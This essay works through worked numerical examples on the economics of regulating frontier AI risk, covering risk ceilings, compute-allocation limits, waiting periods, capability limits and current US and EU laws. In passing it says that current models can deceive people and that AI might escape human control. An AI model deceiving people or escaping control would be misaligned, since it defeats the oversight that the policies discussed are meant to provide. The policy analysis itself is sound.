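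People disagree about whether a company that obeys safety rules should still be liable for harm. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than the innovator, meeting a safety standard should sometimes reduce or remove the company's liability. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits may stop useful products. This could help with a $500 billion accident, where the hypothetical company refuses any risk above 9.1% although the world would accept up to 33%. Amodei thinks compliance should not protect a company from liability. His position is stronger when the possible harm is a $5 trillion catastrophe, because removing liability would leave the company with even less to lose.

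### Weitzman's test for a price or a limit

A government that acts before harm occurs can set either a price, such as a tax, or a limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared the two. Governments usually don't know how much it costs companies to be safer, so they can't predict how much safety a tax will produce or how much companies will have to spend to meet a limit.

Suppose a river can absorb ten tons of waste, but an eleventh ton would kill all the fish. A limit of ten tons is better than a tax here, because a factory whose cleaning costs are higher than the government expected may pay the tax and dump fifteen tons. If every ton did $50 of damage instead, a tax of $50 per ton would be better, because a limit might force the factory to spend $200 to prevent $50 of damage.

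When costs and benefits change at a steady rate, Weitzman's result is:

advantage of a price over a limit = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is how much more each unit of safety costs than the one before, b is how much less each unit benefits the world than the one before, and σ² (the variance) measures how uncertain the government is about the cost. Suppose each percentage point of risk removed costs $10 billion more than the one before, and the cost of each point may turn out $20 billion higher or lower than expected. In billions of dollars, c is 10 and σ² is 400. If every point is worth the same to the world, b is zero and the price is better than the limit by 400 × 10 / 200 = $20 billion. If b is 30, the limit is better by $40 billion.

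In the invented case, each percentage point of risk the company removes is worth $52.5 billion to the world, no matter how many it has already removed. The test therefore favours a price. But the government would have to measure p, the risk that the release adds, to set the price, and the company would have to be able to pay it.

A limit makes more sense than a tax when a small improvement in capability makes a model much more dangerous. A model that explains published biology may do little harm, while a slightly better one could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. If the tax were a little too low, companies would pay it and release the second model.

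### A ceiling on risk

A risk ceiling is the highest probability of catastrophe that a developer is allowed to accept. For the invented release, a ceiling of 4.76% leads to the same decisions as comparing the expected benefits and harms to the whole world. The company still releases the model at a 3% or 4% risk. At 6% it has to wait, which saves the world $65 billion on average. At 12% it would wait even without the ceiling. A flat fee of $23.8 billion on every release would have the same effect, but the ceiling collects no money.

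The ceiling also gives the company a reason to pay for the $20 billion of testing that would cut the risk from 6% to 3%, because it can't release the model otherwise. Once the risk is 3%, the ceiling gives the company no reason to reduce it further, even where more testing would benefit the world by more than it costs.

The right ceiling on risk depends on how useful the model is. If releasing it early would bring the world only $25 billion, the ceiling should be 25/5,025, or about 0.5%. If the ceiling were 4.76% for every model, a company could release a minor upgrade that carried a 4% risk and cost the world $176 billion on average.

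### What mistakes cost

If the true risk is 6% and the regulator thinks it is 4%, the company releases the model and the world has an expected loss of $65 billion. If the true risk is 4% and the regulator thinks it is 6%, the world misses an expected gain of $40 billion. A regulator that knows the risk is either 4% or 6% should therefore approve the release only if it is at least 62% sure that the risk is 4%.

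A regulator can make many mistakes and still be useful. Suppose half of all new models carry a 6% risk and the other half 4%, and the regulator judges 80% of each kind correctly. Its decisions are then worth an average of $9.5 billion per model to the world. With no regulator, the company would release every model, and the world would lose an average of $12.5 billion per model. Banning every model would be worth zero, which would be better than relying on the regulator if it were right less than 62% of the time.

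If the catastrophe is extinction, the risk ceiling for the hypothetical release falls to about 1 in 32,000. No current test can verify a risk that low. Even if testers could repeat the release safely, they would need about 96,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a much higher ceiling as an example, a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. At exactly 1% a month, the cumulative risk would be 11.4% after one year and 45% after five. If the rule let each of five companies take a separate 1% risk, the combined risk would be almost 5% a month.

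The group would argue that the alternative is worse. In one of its examples, which Gan uses, an 18-month period of rapid progress carries a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI. With a limit of 1% a month, the risk over the same period would be 16.5%. This would be a large improvement if the 75% is roughly right, but the limit is very permissive if the danger is much smaller.

Lifland and colleagues think a well-run ceiling on risk would be the ideal rule, because companies could choose any method that lowered the risk. For example, they might all agree to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk. Because these estimates are subjective, an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them more easily than simpler rules.

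### Limits on things that inspectors can measure

Most current proposals limit something easier to measure than the probability of catastrophe.

| Proposed by | What the rule measures | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | How a company divides its computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Age of the models that help with AI research | Perhaps nine months at least |
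| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | 15% at most |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Time before a much more capable model may help build better ones | 60–90 days at first |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | How far AI exceeds human abilities | A limit that rises as safeguards improve |

The first rule would let a company use at most 5% of its computing power to make models more capable. Inspectors might struggle to tell that work from safety research, so Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from work labeled as safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise valuable capabilities work as safety research, because its rivals could read it.

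Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how inspectors could check the 15% limit. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each one by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company starts out using 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and want governments to use the time to agree on more lasting rules.

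Enforcing other limits also requires these records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Limits on computing power delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. If a limit held back two versions of the hypothetical model, one with a 3% risk and one with a 6% risk, the world would forgo an expected gain of $92.5 billion from the first and avoid an expected loss of $65 billion from the second. The delay would have a net cost of $27.5 billion, unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

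Amodei argues in his September essay that researchers could now make good use of the extra time from a slowdown. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from studying them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

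His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the companies, the waiting period in the table, and limits on capabilities that advance faster than safety and security. The waiting period is meant to stop AI from quickly building its own successors. In response, Lifland estimates that a wait of 60–90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer.

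Amodei would also let the government block a company from releasing new models or using them internally. Lifland expects many disputed decisions, since nobody can yet assess the risks well. He still supports the power because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest. This externality argument for rules applies even if the regulator is no better informed than the company.

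### OpenAI's proposed limit on capabilities

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want all frontier developers to accept shared limits and to show that their safeguards work before moving to a higher level, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They worry even about AI whose goals match people's. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

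A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity for them is 4, the same as if it had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

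A company could obey such a limit while its models became more dangerous. For example, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

### Who should give up computing power

The computing power for extra safety research can come from what would otherwise serve customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares the two sources by how much each reduces the risk per unit of service customers lose.

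The model starts with a laboratory using half of its computing power for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value of their service during the 18 months of rapid progress. If all the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, their share falls to about 35%, safety's share rises to about 15%, and no new AI model is delayed.

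Moving a unit of computing power away from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than moving one away from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the laboratory can give them once it finishes its capability research. Halving the share of computing power for capability research would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months.

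The better source therefore depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use. If they could use all of it, their share would rise to 95% at the end of the period. They would then lose a lot from a delay, and taking computing power from customers now would reduce the danger more per unit of lost service than taking it from research (0.084 versus 0.062). If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45% and research would be the better source (0.111 versus 0.084). The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5%.

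The answer also changes if research already uses more than about 64% of computing power. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those figures, Gan finds that capability research should use less computing power, even if customers could use all the computing power this freed.

Safety research should also get more of its computing power early, because knowledge gained early protects against all later danger. But the model's figures depend on judgments about AI risk rather than measurements. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to fit a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The model also leaves out the laboratory's own interests and assumes that a regulator can see and control how the laboratory uses its chips.

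### Whether waiting or using AI teaches more

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues for gradual adoption. In its model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and industries that have already adopted it may be unable to stop using it when a danger appears. It is therefore better to start with a few uses and add more as time passes without a disaster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

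Joshua Gans reached a different result in 2025 by changing the assumption about how people learn. He notes that when people learn from adoption itself, this generally favours faster adoption.

Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be harmless, with a benefit of $10 billion a year, or harmful, with a cost of $30 billion a year. Using it everywhere would lose $10 billion on average in the first year. If researchers will find out which it is within a year even if nobody uses it, it is better to wait. If they can find out only by watching people use it, they learn nothing by waiting. Using it at a tenth of full scale would lose $1 billion on average in the first year. If that showed whether the system was harmful, people could then use it everywhere if it was harmless and stop using it if it was not, for an average gain of $5 billion every year afterwards.

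Gans's argument is strongest when people can stop using a system that turns out to be harmful. It applies much better to chatbots that give bad legal advice than to a model that might escape human control during its first week. Researchers would have to learn about that danger from controlled tests and weaker models.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

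Neither law sets a maximum risk. The hypothetical company could lawfully release its model at a 6% risk if its published plan allowed this and it told the truth about the danger.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test the models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce risks to society at large, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

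| Law | Highest fine | Share of the invented company's $50 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.006% |
| European Union | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 3%, if the company's revenue is $50 billion |

At a 6% risk, the hypothetical company expects to gain $17 billion from releasing the model, so a fine would have to be larger than that to stop it. Under the EU's 3% rule, a fine that large would require yearly revenue above $567 billion. The Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal matters more, because a company can't just pay a fine and carry on, but the Commission has to use that power before a catastrophe to prevent it.

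In December 2026 California legislators introduced a stricter bill, SB 27, which would apply to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research. It would limit the share of computing power they use for that research from April 2027, and make them wait before using a new model to automate it. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, think it could meaningfully slow AI development.

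Legislators have little experience with limiting the pace of AI development. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI would involve, and that policymakers may rush into a flawed version if no one works out a better one first.

### Capture and foreign rivals

Companies can also shape rules to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them, for instance by keeping out competitors. If a safety rule costs every developer $100 million, the hypothetical company loses 0.2% of its $50 billion gain, while a start-up may have to close. SB 27 partly avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers.

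Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A slowdown could protect that lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits and pay for their own inspectors, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be bad for the world.

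Foreign developers could still go ahead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they would have weaker American models to copy or steal. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so reducing it that much would probably require an international agreement.

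A national rule can still be worthwhile even if foreign developers might ignore it. Suppose blocking the hypothetical release could lead a foreign company to release a similar model, with an 8% risk, that it would otherwise have held back. The foreign release would cost the world $170 billion on average, while blocking the first one saves $65 billion. The rule benefits the world as long as the chance that it triggers the foreign release is below 65/170, or about 38%.
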